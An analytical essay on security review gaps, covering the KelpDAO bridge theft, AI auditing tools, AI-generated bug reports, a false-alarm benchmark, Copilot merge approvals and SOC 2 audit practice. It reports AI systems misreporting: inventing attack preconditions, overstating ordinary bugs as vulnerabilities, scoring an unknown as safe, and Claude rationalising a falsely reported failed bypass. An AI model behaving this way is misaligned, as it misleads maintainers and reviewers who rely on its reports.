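This was 74% of the escrow, according to Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026). The attackers never obtained the verifier's signing keys and didn't need them. LayerZero says "the signing service's design assumed its RPC layer was honest". The RPC layer is the set of nodes the service relies on for blockchain data.

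Falling back on whichever nodes still respond is sensible in an ordinary outage because it keeps the bridge running, but during an attack it lets the attackers choose which nodes the verifier relies on. LayerZero's verifier now requires agreement from several independent nodes, with different providers in different places.

The losses spread to Aave, a service that lends cryptocurrency against collateral. According to the auditing firm OpenZeppelin, the attackers deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH there and borrowed about $190 million in ether against it. This left Aave with between $123 million and $230 million in bad debt, depending on how it divides the losses. Aave stated that nobody had exploited its contracts.

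| Part of the system | What it did on April 18 | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|
| LayerZero's signing service | Signed the message that its nodes reported | The nodes were honest |
| The verifier's contract on Ethereum | Accepted signatures made with the registered keys | The signing service signed only true messages |
| Kelp's contract | Released the tokens after one verifier approved | That verifier was right |
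| LayerZero's monitoring | Received true answers and raised no alarm | The nodes gave the verifier the same answers |
| Aave | Lent ether against rsETH | The rsETH still had its backing |

Each part followed its own rules, so a reviewer who examined any one of them alone could have reasonably approved it.

### Why the audits left the setting out

Several firms had audited Kelp's contracts. KernelDAO's *Audits*, a page in the project's documentation, lists Sigma Prime, Code4rena, MixBytes and Bailsec and states that they "thoroughly evaluated the protocol's security and functionality". But the number of verifiers the bridge requires is a setting. The contract's code is the same whether that number is one or five, so a reviewer can't learn it by reading the code. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell from TensorFlow's function for dividing an array whether a caller will ever ask for zero parts.

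Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) describes the setting as a trust assumption about outside infrastructure that was never in the audits' scope. OpenZeppelin argues that no contract audit would have caught it. Such audits look for errors in the code and typically don't examine how a project configures other companies' services or what happens if those services are compromised.

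That fairly describes what customers usually order, but an auditor could have counted Kelp's verifiers from public blockchain data if the job had included it. Analysts have since done this for thousands of LayerZero applications.

LayerZero's bug bounty, which pays people who report vulnerabilities, excluded applications' choices of verifier. According to CoinDesk (2026), LayerZero explained that otherwise anyone could set up an application, become its only verifier and claim a reward. The exclusion was reasonable, but it meant that the bounty gave nobody a reason to report Kelp's setup. LayerZero's verifier signed messages for any application, whatever its settings. Kelp's auditors, LayerZero's bounty programme and LayerZero's verifier therefore all left Kelp's setup unchecked.

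Failures outside the code are generally expensive. In *Beyond the Audit*, Bonuccelli reports that failures of operational security accounted for two-thirds of the money stolen in a sample of 135 cryptocurrency hacks. Bonuccelli's company, Dedaub, sells operational security services, and OpenZeppelin and Runtime Verification also sell services meant to fill the gap they describe. But readers don't have to rely on these companies' account of the Kelp theft, because LayerZero also reports that the contracts worked and that the setting and the nodes failed.

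### Who chose a single verifier

LayerZero and Kelp blamed each other. The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) called it "a direct consequence of their single-DVN setup" (DVN is LayerZero's term for a verifier). It said LayerZero had consistently recommended using several verifiers and had discussed this with Kelp.

Kelp responded a day later that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's documentation, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*. Kelp also said that the two teams had been in contact since January 2024 and that LayerZero had never specifically advised it to change the setting.

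In May, Kelp went further and said that LayerZero had approved the setup. Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed* notes that LayerZero's own quickstart guide included single-verifier configurations. It also cites data showing that about 47% of roughly 2,665 active LayerZero applications had used a single verifier in the previous 90 days. In *47% of LayerZero OApps Could be the Next Kelp DAO*, Loke estimates that more than $4.5 billion is still exposed to the same risk.

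LayerZero replied that Kelp had started with several verifiers and "then manually downgraded to a 1/1". It added that its defaults use several verifiers on almost all routes, and that its single-verifier templates point to a dummy verifier that rejects every message until developers choose a real one.

LayerZero's full report of May 18 repeats that Kelp reduced the number of verifiers it required from two to one. Accounts differ on when this happened, and some place it only hours before the theft. The report gives no date for the change, and its timeline doesn't support the "hours before" version. The attackers' long preparation doesn't settle the date either, because they broke into LayerZero and could have started without Kelp in mind, since so many applications relied on a single verifier.

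The two companies' claims are partly compatible. LayerZero could have recommended several verifiers in its general guidance while its staff raised no objection to Kelp's setup. The claims about the default are harder to reconcile, because a team that lowers a setting from two to one has not kept the default. But if Kelp changed the setting to match an example in LayerZero's guide, LayerZero has little basis for calling the result reckless.

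LayerZero later apologised for how it handled the aftermath. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, it admitted that it should not have let its verifier be the only one for high-value transactions. Kelp still says that LayerZero approved the configuration, according to the news site The Defiant, and has moved its bridge to Chainlink, a competitor.

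Whoever is right, each company relied on the other. Kelp's defence depends on the assumption that LayerZero would have objected to a dangerous setting, while LayerZero assumed that its customers would follow its advice. Neither assumption was in the code, so a contract review could not have tested them.

### The AI audit of April 6

On April 6, someone assessed Kelp with an open-source AI auditing tool. According to BroadChain's *Open Source AI Tool Warned of Kelp DAO's $292 Million Vulnerability* (2026), which relays a report from the news outlet PANews, the audit listed the opaque verifier configuration as an information gap. It also flagged a single point of failure across 16 blockchains and listed similarities to the designs of Ronin and Harmony, two bridges that attackers had already robbed.

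The audit nevertheless gave Kelp 72 out of 100, a medium risk rating. BroadChain's *Open-Source AI Tool Warned of $292 Million Kelp DAO Vulnerability* (2026) reports an acknowledgement that this score was too lenient and that the audit should have rated the bridge high risk.

The audit identified the right part of the system and a similar kind of attack, but it apparently did not establish that Kelp required only one verifier, so "warned of the vulnerability" is a generous description. The "single point of failure" may have referred to Kelp's use of LayerZero on all 16 blockchains, which would have been a single point of failure even with three verifiers. It's also hard to judge the warning without knowing how often the tool gives the same one to projects that are never robbed.

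No outside audit could have discovered that attackers were already inside LayerZero's cloud systems, since even the security software on the developer's computer had missed the malware. But the number of verifiers was public. If Kelp had learned on April 6 that one compromised verifier could empty the escrow, it would have had twelve days to require a second, independent one, which would have protected it even though nobody knew about the break-in.

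### When a gap changes the verdict

A reviewer can list something as unknown and still calculate the rating as if the answer were reassuring. Li's *DeFi Security Audit*, a set of instructions and scripts for AI agents, shows how easily this can happen. It probably produced the April 6 report, because it uses a matching risk scale and also checks for attacks like those on Ronin and Harmony. The version Li published after the theft has several changes marked "Kelp lesson".

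The tool starts at 100 points and subtracts a fixed number for each warning sign: 25 if it is critical, 15 if high, 8 if medium and 5 if low. A score of 50 to 79 is medium risk. One of the new rules subtracts 15 points from a project that relies on a single bridge provider across five or more blockchains. If nothing else about Kelp's score changed, this would lower it from 72 to 57, still medium risk. The tool also subtracts 8 points if three or more lending services accept the bridged token without limits. Those 8 points would bring the score down to 49, just inside the high-risk range.

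Neither deduction depends on the number of verifiers. Publicly documenting its verifiers earns a project 5 points on a separate score for how much the tool could confirm, even if there is only one verifier. The available points on that score add up to 120, but the scale ends at 100, so a project could reach full confidence without revealing its verifiers.

The same tool treats missing code much more severely. If a contract's source code is unavailable, the agent subtracts 15 points and must "assume the worst". An undisclosed verifier setting can be just as dangerous, as Kelp's was, but the tool has no comparable rule for it.

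Other parts of the tool partly account for the gap. An undocumented verifier setup is one of nine signs of a theft like Kelp's, and any three of them trigger a warning. The tool also calculates an overall rating from several categories of risk. The bridge category now counts double for projects on five or more blockchains, so a high-risk bridge is enough to make such a project high-risk overall. However, the AI agent still has to rate the bridge, and the instructions don't cover what to do if it can't find the verifier settings.

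A rough calculation shows what ignoring the gap can cost. Suppose a bridge with one verifier has a 5% chance of a major theft in a year, and a bridge with several has a 0.5% chance. If 47% of applications use a single verifier, a reviewer who knows nothing else about a bridge should estimate its risk as

0.47 × 5% + 0.53 × 0.5% ≈ 2.6%

This is about five times the risk of a bridge with several verifiers. A reviewer who mentions the gap but still reports 0.5% has assumed that the bridge has several verifiers. The theft probabilities are invented, and projects that hold a lot of money may choose more verifiers than average, but the estimate would stay well above 0.5% unless single verifiers were rare.

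Lowering the rating for every unknown would produce too many false alarms, so reviewers have to decide which unknowns matter. OpenZeppelin proposes a useful test, asking what the worst outcome would be if any single outside component were compromised. A compromised logo server might do little harm, even if it was undocumented, but compromised bridge verifiers could lead to the loss of the whole escrow. An unknown verifier setting should therefore weigh heavily until someone checks it.

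Checking a project's configuration is usually better than guessing how many points to deduct for it. ClawHub's *DeFi Security Audit* page for version 1.1.0 describes a tool that relied on web searches, public data services and one script for checking tokens. The version after the theft also includes a "layerzero-dvn-check" script. If the script works as its name suggests, it could help more than all the new deductions, because the agent can use it to find out how many verifiers a project requires.

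### Settings that change after the review

A correct answer can go out of date. If Kelp did once require two verifiers, a reviewer at that time would have correctly reported two, and the report would have become wrong when Kelp changed the setting. Changing it would not have required editing the contract's code, so a team that requests a new review only when its code changes would not have requested one.

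The change could also be easy to make. According to LayerZero, a single private key controlled the account that could change Kelp's verifier settings. LayerZero recommends an account that needs approval from several people, so that one stolen key is not enough to weaken the settings.

Reports from Li's tool expire 90 days after the audit, or sooner if the value held in the project changes by more than 30% or the project has a governance upgrade or a security incident. This list doesn't explicitly include a change to the required verifiers, so a reader could rely on a report that describes two required verifiers for weeks after the project had switched to one.

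LayerZero has now moved part of the check into its own service. Before signing a message, its verifier reads the application's current settings and refuses to sign if it is the only verifier required. This works even if nobody orders another audit. Sun and colleagues added a similar gate to CryptoProver after their agent ignored written rules. LayerZero also plans to make applications require at least three verifiers by default.

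LayerZero's system still allows an application to rely entirely on another company's verifier, and the gate doesn't cover that case. The gate also counts verifiers without checking that they are independent, and two verifiers that read from the same compromised nodes would sign the same false message. LayerZero says it will work with the operators of other verifiers to get them to use a wider range of nodes.

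## When the model invents its own premises

The AI audit of Kelp noted that a decisive setting was unknown, then rated the project almost as if the setting were safe. Models also make the opposite mistake by reporting flaws that an attacker could use only under conditions the threat model rules out, such as a stolen key. These false alarms can be hard to dismiss because their description of the code may be entirely accurate.

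### A signed cookie and a leaked key

In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the open-source maintainer defnull gives four examples from reports that defnull received. One concerns cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and gets back with later requests. The software in the report signs each cookie with a secret key. When a cookie comes back, the software checks the signature and unpacks the data with pickle, a Python tool. Unpacking a stranger's data with pickle is dangerous because the data can contain commands, which the server will then run. The report warned that if the signing key leaked, an attacker could run code on the server this way.

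The report correctly stated that cookies arrive from visitors' browsers, that the software unpacks them with pickle, and that pickle can run commands. But it was wrong about who controls the input. A visitor can send any cookie, but the software unpacks only those the server has signed. The threat model includes the premise that the signing key is secret, and the report assumed the opposite. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it showed that S does not guarantee R when W is false, which is true of almost any program.

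Another report claimed that an attacker could crash a program by sending invalid text to an internal function, but the demonstration called that function directly, bypassing the checks that normally surround it. The remaining two reports assumed that someone had put a link to a system file in a public folder, and that an application developer had ignored all security practices.

Keys do leak, of course. How much a flaw matters depends on how likely its precondition, C, is and on how much harm the flaw adds once C is true:

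added risk = P(C) × (harm given C with the flaw − harm given C without it)

defnull recommends something close to this subtraction, because the precondition is sometimes worse than the flaw itself. By this test, the cookie report is the least foolish of the four. Someone with the key could already forge cookies and perhaps log in as another user, but pickle would also let them take over the server. A maintainer could reasonably switch to a safer format and still decline to call the old one a vulnerability. defnull allows for such cases too, but thinks that a public bug report is usually enough.

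In defnull's experience, models invent preconditions most often when asked to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. This is one maintainer's impression, but it fits Shahriar and colleagues' finding that asking for violations produces more false alarms. defnull's remedy is to ask for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions, or for a real example of how the precondition could arise. If nobody can explain how it could arise, the reviewer shouldn't assume it.

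### What curl and the Linux kernel exclude

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, is part of an enormous number of other products. In their disclosure policy, the maintainers of curl list many kinds of problem that they don't consider vulnerabilities, with a reason for each. For example, they exclude attacks that trick someone into running a specially crafted curl command, because the attacker could just as well trick that person into running a command that deletes everything on the computer. The harm is about the same with or without the flaw, so the added risk is close to zero. They also exclude most crashes that a malicious server can cause, since such a server can already disrupt a transfer by stalling.

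In April 2026, *Internal application wrapper or script using curl* (rougerseven7, 2026) reported a "critical" flaw involving a curl option called "-guid". The report acknowledged that curl has no such option, but proposed that some company's internal script might accept it and might fill it with unchecked user input. It is unknown whether an AI model wrote the report, but it is a clear example of a fabricated condition.

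The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, got a comparable list in May 2026. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, explained in *Documentation* (2026) that automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, most of which concerned regular bugs. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, now lists the protections the kernel provides, such as keeping one user's private files from other ordinary users. The document excludes anything administrators do with powers they already have, attacks that need billions of attempts, and bugs that someone can trigger only by mounting a malicious disk image. A bug that helps only an attacker who has already broken through another protection counts as a weakness, not a vulnerability. The cookie report would probably fall under that rule.

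*Security bugs*, a companion guide for bug reporters in the Linux kernel documentation, says that many AI-generated reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". It asks people to have their AI tools read the threat model before evaluating a bug.

### Real bugs with the wrong label

Maintainers' complaints about AI reports have changed quickly. In 2025, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted about one hallucinated AI report a week, according to LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). By April 2026, the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that most of the new reports were correct and that different people were now reporting the same bugs. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), was more critical. He wrote that models were very good at finding suspected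 security issues in the kernel, but that at least a third of their results were wrong or harmful, even with the best tools.

curl provides better numbers. Its maintainers enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On November 5, 2026, the service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

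| The maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the flaw it warned about | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only five were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they greatly overuse the word "vulnerability". About 80% of them described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year. Part of that difference arose because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. The service had also rated 44 of its findings as low severity.

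Many recent reports to curl depend on what Stenberg calls "crazy" combinations of options. Either no real application is likely to use the combination, or it fails every time, so a developer would notice immediately. These conditions are also fabricated, because the model has shown that a sequence of calls goes wrong but only assumed that some application makes those calls.

Ignoring AI reports would be a mistake, and Stenberg firmly rejects the idea. Made-up reports have almost disappeared since the spring of 2026. The curl project has confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far this year, and AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports it received in recent months. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the maintainers released a new version a few weeks early in October because one report had revealed a significant flaw. Red Hat describes how an Anthropic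 researcher used Claude Code to find a 23-year-old vulnerability in the Linux kernel.

### The Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks dangerous. According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, the benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 languages and covers more than 70 categories of weakness. AWS scores 9,695 of the samples and mixes in the rest unscored to make it harder to tune a model to the test.

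The safe samples contain a familiar vulnerability pattern and something that makes it harmless. For example, a web page might use a visitor's text to search a database. This is a classic way to let strangers run their own database commands, but the safe version sends the text separately from the command, so the database never treats it as one. AWS generated each sample, tested it on leading models and made it harder if they got it right too easily. Several independent reviewers then checked each label. If a dispute remained, AWS moved the sample to the unscored group instead of relabeling it. People who checked 100 random scored samples found no wrong labels.

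AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. One asked directly for a verdict. The other, which AWS calls proof-of-exploit prompting, made the model show that an attack would work. The table gives results for six of the models. "False alarms" is the share of safe samples that a model called vulnerable, and "missed" is the share of vulnerable samples that it called safe.

| Model | False alarms, direct | Missed, direct | False alarms, with proof | Missed, with proof |
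|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, most of the models flagged nearly everything as vulnerable. AWS's minimum standard for production use is a rate below 10% for each kind of error, and no model met it with either prompt.

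The demand for proof made the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, not just more cautious. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, changes in wording raised or lowered detections and false alarms by about the same amount, but here false alarms fell much further than detections. The gap between the share of vulnerable samples flagged and the share of safe samples flagged grew for all 12 models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it grew from about 9 percentage points to 50. Perhaps a model that has to construct an attack follows the input through the code and finds the protection along the way. Claude Opus 5 improved only from 53 points to 58, possibly because it already does some of this without being told.

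These false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be for the same models on ordinary code, because AWS removed the samples that models found easy. The models also had only one attempt and no tools. AWS doubts that more attempts would solve the problem, since a failed attack doesn't prove that the code is safe. That's fair, though an agent that could run the program would learn more about the program's surroundings.

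The benchmark also includes 2,707 samples in which the correct answer depends on where the code is deployed. The same code appears in different deployments, and in one of them, for example, a network rule blocks the connection an attacker would need. According to AWS, models did even worse on these samples, flagging the code without accounting for the rule right next to it. This is odd because some models readily accepted false assurances from Liu and Gao's program analyser. The difference is possibly because the analyser's notes stated a conclusion ("line 12 checks this index"), whereas the model has to infer from a network rule that it stops the attack. If so, a sentence in a README saying the code is protected might affect a model's answer more than the actual protection would.

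Checkmarx's *Unearned Confidence* describes a similar mistake about a default setting. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether a fix for file uploads in the medical records program OpenEMR was sufficient. Claude said it wasn't, partly because an important check runs only when a certain setting is on. The setting is on by default, and Claude changed its assessment after Checkmarx pointed this out. This is a single example from a company with a commercial interest in the result, and Claude was right that a clinic could turn the setting off. The best answer would have been that the fix depends on that setting, which is on by default.

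Claude also made the reverse error. It proposed a working bypass for a different OpenEMR fix. When Checkmarx falsely told it that the bypass had failed, Claude gave a convincing technical explanation of why.

### Accepting or doubting the threat model

One way to reduce false alarms is to give the model the project's own threat model. In May, Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found exactly one vulnerability in curl. A day later, Nesbitt's *Not a Security Issue* described running other AI scanners on the same code. The scanners read curl's policy, which was in the repository, and used it to sort their findings. One scanner found that curl could crash on a form with too many parts and built a 150,000-line configuration file to prove it. It then classed the problem as an ordinary bug because an attacker would first have to control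 the user's configuration or command line.

Nesbitt saw fewer irrelevant findings with a written policy than in comparable scans of projects without one. The comparison was informal, but the mechanism makes sense. Nesbitt thinks the reasons in the policy matter most, because a tool can apply them to cases the policy doesn't list.

A scanner that accepts unchecked reasons for dismissing a problem will also accept false ones. For example, it can dismiss a stalled transfer as harmless because applications already have countermeasures, without checking whether any do. A reviewer who must accept the threat model cannot discover that it is wrong, but one who doubts every premise will never run out of findings, since the key might leak, the administrator might be hostile and the processor might be faulty.

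The Deception Benchmark gives a rough idea of how many more vulnerabilities a team would miss if it used stricter standards of evidence to reduce false alarms. Suppose a team has 1,000 suspicious pieces of code, of which 100 are vulnerable, and Claude Opus 5 makes errors at the rates in the table. With the direct prompt, it misses about 5 vulnerabilities and raises about 374 false alarms. When it has to show an attack, it misses about 17 and raises about 224 false alarms. The team therefore avoids about 13 false alarms for each additional vulnerability it misses.

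A bank would probably do the extra investigations. The choice is less obvious for curl, because most of its recent vulnerabilities are minor. In May, SecurityWeek wrote that there were no public reports of attackers using any of the 188 curl vulnerabilities catalogued by then. The calculation also holds only if somebody has time to investigate every alarm. Once maintainers run out of time, more false alarms delay work on real vulnerabilities, so a reviewer who doubts everything can make users less safe.

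The kernel's guide advises people who are unsure to report privately, because the security team would rather look at a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability, but it also warns that ordinary bugs use up the team's capacity. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the latest rules make an exception for bugs found with AI, which go through the public process with no period of secrecy.

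curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public since October 26. Attackers can read them too, a cost that Stenberg acknowledges. But anyone can now challenge a decision that a bug is not a vulnerability, including a developer whose application is an exception to one of curl's assumptions.

### Out of scope for the library, dangerous in the application

When maintainers call a problem out of scope, they are often making someone else responsible for preventing it. They may be right, but the problem may still be a vulnerability in a product that uses their code. The last column of this table gives hypothetical examples.

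| What the maintainers exclude | Their reason | Where it could be a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks in text that curl sends | The user decides what to send | A web application passes on a username that a stranger typed |
| Secrets that remain visible in a curl command | curl can hide only some of them, and only imperfectly | A script includes a password in a command on a shared computer |
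| A malicious server that crashes curl | Applications should be able to handle crashes | A device stops working until someone restarts it |
| A malicious disk image that triggers a kernel bug | Administrators are responsible for what they mount | A desktop system automatically mounts any USB stick |

In many internet protocols, a line break marks the end of a command, so a server may treat whatever follows an unexpected one as a new command. curl's maintainers accept this because they consider sending unusual bytes a feature, and curl cannot distinguish intentional line breaks from unintended ones. The "user" in their policy is whoever calls curl. In a web application, that is the application itself, but the text may come from a visitor, so the application has to check it before passing it to curl. For curl, the premise that callers send only what they mean to send belongs to W, while making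 that premise true is part of the application's S. The same report could therefore be a false alarm if sent to curl but a valid finding if sent to the application's developers.

The maintainers do tell developers about some of these duties. In their security guide for libcurl, they advise people never to put sensitive data in command-line options, because other users of the computer can read them. According to the kernel's threat model, distributions, which are complete operating systems built around the kernel, have their own threat models.

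Severity depends on the deployment too. Kroah-Hartman called recent kernel flaws very minor because few systems still have untrusted users, according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. That rating is reasonable for a laptop with one user, but on a university server with accounts for a thousand students, the same flaw might let any of them read everyone else's files.

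An AI reviewer can easily apply the wrong project's threat model. Applications sometimes include a copy of a library's source code, along with its policy files. If a model reviewing an application finds curl's policy, it might dismiss a line break in a username as out of scope, although the policy was written for people who report bugs to curl. If the application's developers also believe that curl rejects line breaks, while curl's maintainers expect applications to do it, nobody checks the username.

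## How a conditional verdict becomes an approval

Reviews of curl and of the application that uses it can both come back clean even though neither program checks the username. A clean review can lead to a merge approval, an auditor can accept merge approvals as evidence, and customers can buy the product because of the auditor's report. Someone shortens the verdict at each step, and its conditions are easy to leave out.

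### What a clean review means

Makers of AI review tools make fairly modest claims about clean results. An empty report from Anthropic's review command, for example, means only that no finding reached the command's confidence threshold. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, now gives an "approval assessment" of each pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the assessment signals "whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve". GitHub leaves developers to decide what to do with this judgment.

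Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, a collection of GitHub's announcements, reports that combining two AI models raised the share of critical bugs that Copilot caught on a test called ReviewBench from 61.3% to 66.2%, which means the pair still missed about a third. Not all critical bugs are vulnerabilities, and the percentage may be quite different on another team's code, but code can still have serious problems after an AI review finds none.

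The gain from the second model was also small. If two reviewers each caught 61.3% of the bugs and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss 0.387 × 0.387, or 15%, but Copilot's two models together missed 34%. The second model may have been weaker, and GitHub discards suspected false positives when it merges the two lists, which could remove some real bugs. Still, the models probably overlook many of the same things. If neither receives the code of the service in front of the file function, adding a second model doesn't help determine whether that service checks permissions.

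### Copilot's approval

Many teams block a change until a certain number of reviewers have approved it. Since September 1, 2026, Copilot can be one of those reviewers. The feature is in public preview, and GitHub has attached several conditions:

- The assessment appears in every Copilot review, but it does not count towards merging by itself.
- Approvals are off by default. Once an administrator turns them on, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number.
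- Administrators can control approvals for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can choose which files in a repository Copilot may approve.
- If someone adds new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

These precautions are sensible, but they don't preserve the conditions attached to a verdict. Suppose Copilot reviews the file function and comments that it is ready to approve as long as the service in front has checked permissions. If Copilot's approvals are turned off, a developer has to decide how to handle that condition. If they are turned on, Copilot might submit an approval along with the comment, and the required-approvals rule would count it. The code could then be merged without anyone reading the condition in the comment.

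Dismissing an approval after new commits protects against changes to the reviewed code, but not against changes elsewhere that affect it. If the colleague adds the mobile app's route in another repository, that commit doesn't trigger GitHub to dismiss Copilot's approval of the file function. Kelp had a similar problem, because its verifier setting could change while the audited contract stayed the same.

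Limiting which files Copilot may approve is useful, but it is hard to tell which files are safe to include. Even documentation carries some risk, though an administrator might start there because a mistake in it can't break the program. If someone edits the README to say that the service in front of the program checks every request, Copilot may approve the edit because it is clear and plausible. The claim then becomes a premise for any AI reviewer that reads the README, even though no person has checked it.

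### Reviewers who start from a model's answer

A team can require human approval as well as Copilot's. How much this helps depends on whether the human looks for problems that Copilot missed.

The early experiments on reliance tested people writing code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts wrote more secure code. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller effect. Among 58 students writing a program in C, those with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one.

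Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because coding assistants have improved a great deal. The overconfidence may outlast the bad code, since people have fewer chances to learn distrust when an assistant is usually right.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the situation of someone who approves a merge. Twenty-nine experts reviewed programs, some starting from a review written by a language model. Those given the model's review accepted most of its findings and tended to look at the places it had flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems than experts who worked without AI help, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

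Unlike the programmers in Perry and colleagues' experiment, these reviewers did not become more confident. They may therefore have known that the model could miss something and still searched mostly where it pointed. Liu and Gao's checklist had a similar effect on deepseek-chat. The experiment included only 29 experts and covered code quality in general, but it gives some reason to doubt that a human approval after an AI review is worth as much as an independent one.

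Suppose Copilot misses 34% of serious bugs and a human working alone misses 40% (an invented figure). If their misses are independent, about 14% of the bugs get past both. If the human looks only where Copilot has pointed, at least 34% get past both, because the human finds nothing new. Real reviewers will fall somewhere between these two cases. A team could get closer to the first by having the human review the change before reading Copilot's comments.

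### What a SOC 2 report attests

Customers rarely see a company's code or its merge approvals, so many ask for a SOC 2 report as evidence of security. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations under American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) standards. A control is a measure such as encrypting laptops or reviewing changes before release. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that an independent certified public accountant (CPA) examines whether a company's controls over customer data are suitably designed and work effectively.

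The company describes its system and its controls. The auditor decides how to test the controls, examines the evidence and writes the conclusion. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, often several months. The examination may cover some or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

A SOC 2 report is therefore full of conditions, and its readers are supposed to understand them. According to Journal of Accountancy, companies may give the report only to specified parties who know enough about the system and the service. The journal also says that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance", although vendors routinely promise it. A company that advertises itself as "SOC 2 compliant" has reduced a long description of its system, tests and exceptions to a label.

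An AI review could enter such a report through an ordinary control. Suppose the company that owns the file function requires an approval for every change before release. The auditor selects 25 changes, finds an approval on each and notes no exceptions. If Copilot gave those approvals, the sample could look just as good as if people had given them. The auditor's finding that the approvals exist would be true. But the evidence would no longer include Copilot's condition about the service in front, and a customer might take the report as assurance that strangers can't read their files.

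A good auditor would ask who or what had approved the changes and whether the control was still suitable. That takes time, and the market doesn't always reward it. CPAs complain in the Journal of Accountancy that SOC software vendors promise reports within weeks or even hours, and that this pressures auditors to do superficial work. Terry O'Brien of the auditing firm Schellman says that any five reports from some providers are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". The vendors respond that their tools make examinations cheaper and easier to get. CPAs acknowledge that the software has one real benefit. It can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, so people don't have to handle dozens of screenshots.

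### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver made much more serious accusations against one vendor, Delve. Two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million by selling AI software for compliance work. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), who says their employer was a client, alleged that the company fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that audit firms signed them without checking. Delve denies this.

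The accusations rest largely on draft reports that DeepDelver says leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, 493 of which contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. Some drafts already included the auditor's tests, results and final conclusion before the client had supplied a signature or a description of their company.

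| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance | Auditors supply the templates, and Delve does not prescribe final reports |
| Delve gave clients fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | Delve does not fake evidence, and its templates are starting points that customers have to review and modify |
| The audit firms approved reports without checking them | The firms are independent and accredited, other platforms use them too, and customers can choose their own |
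| The product contained almost no real AI | It automated 70% of a security questionnaire and runs more than 600 automated tests |

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that similar reports are to be expected because most platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards. Delve published its reply on March 20, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve later stated that independent, licensed firms issue the reports and that it does not sign them.

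This explains identical controls well, but it is a weaker explanation for identical results. DeepDelver counted 259 Type II drafts, all stating that the auditor could not test whether the client deleted departing customers' data, because no customers had left. If each client had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be about two in a million.

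Another result in all 259 drafts didn't fit its control. The control was that the company has cybersecurity insurance, and the result was that the auditor could not test this because there had been no security incidents. But an auditor can test it by asking to see the policy, whether or not there has been an incident.

The most innocent explanation is that these were placeholders, which the auditors later replaced with their own findings. DeepDelver replies that only the signature differed between the drafts and the finished reports, and gives two clients as examples. If this is true of most of the reports, that explanation is hard to defend. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence than any comparison of texts, since they should record which tests somebody performed and the results.

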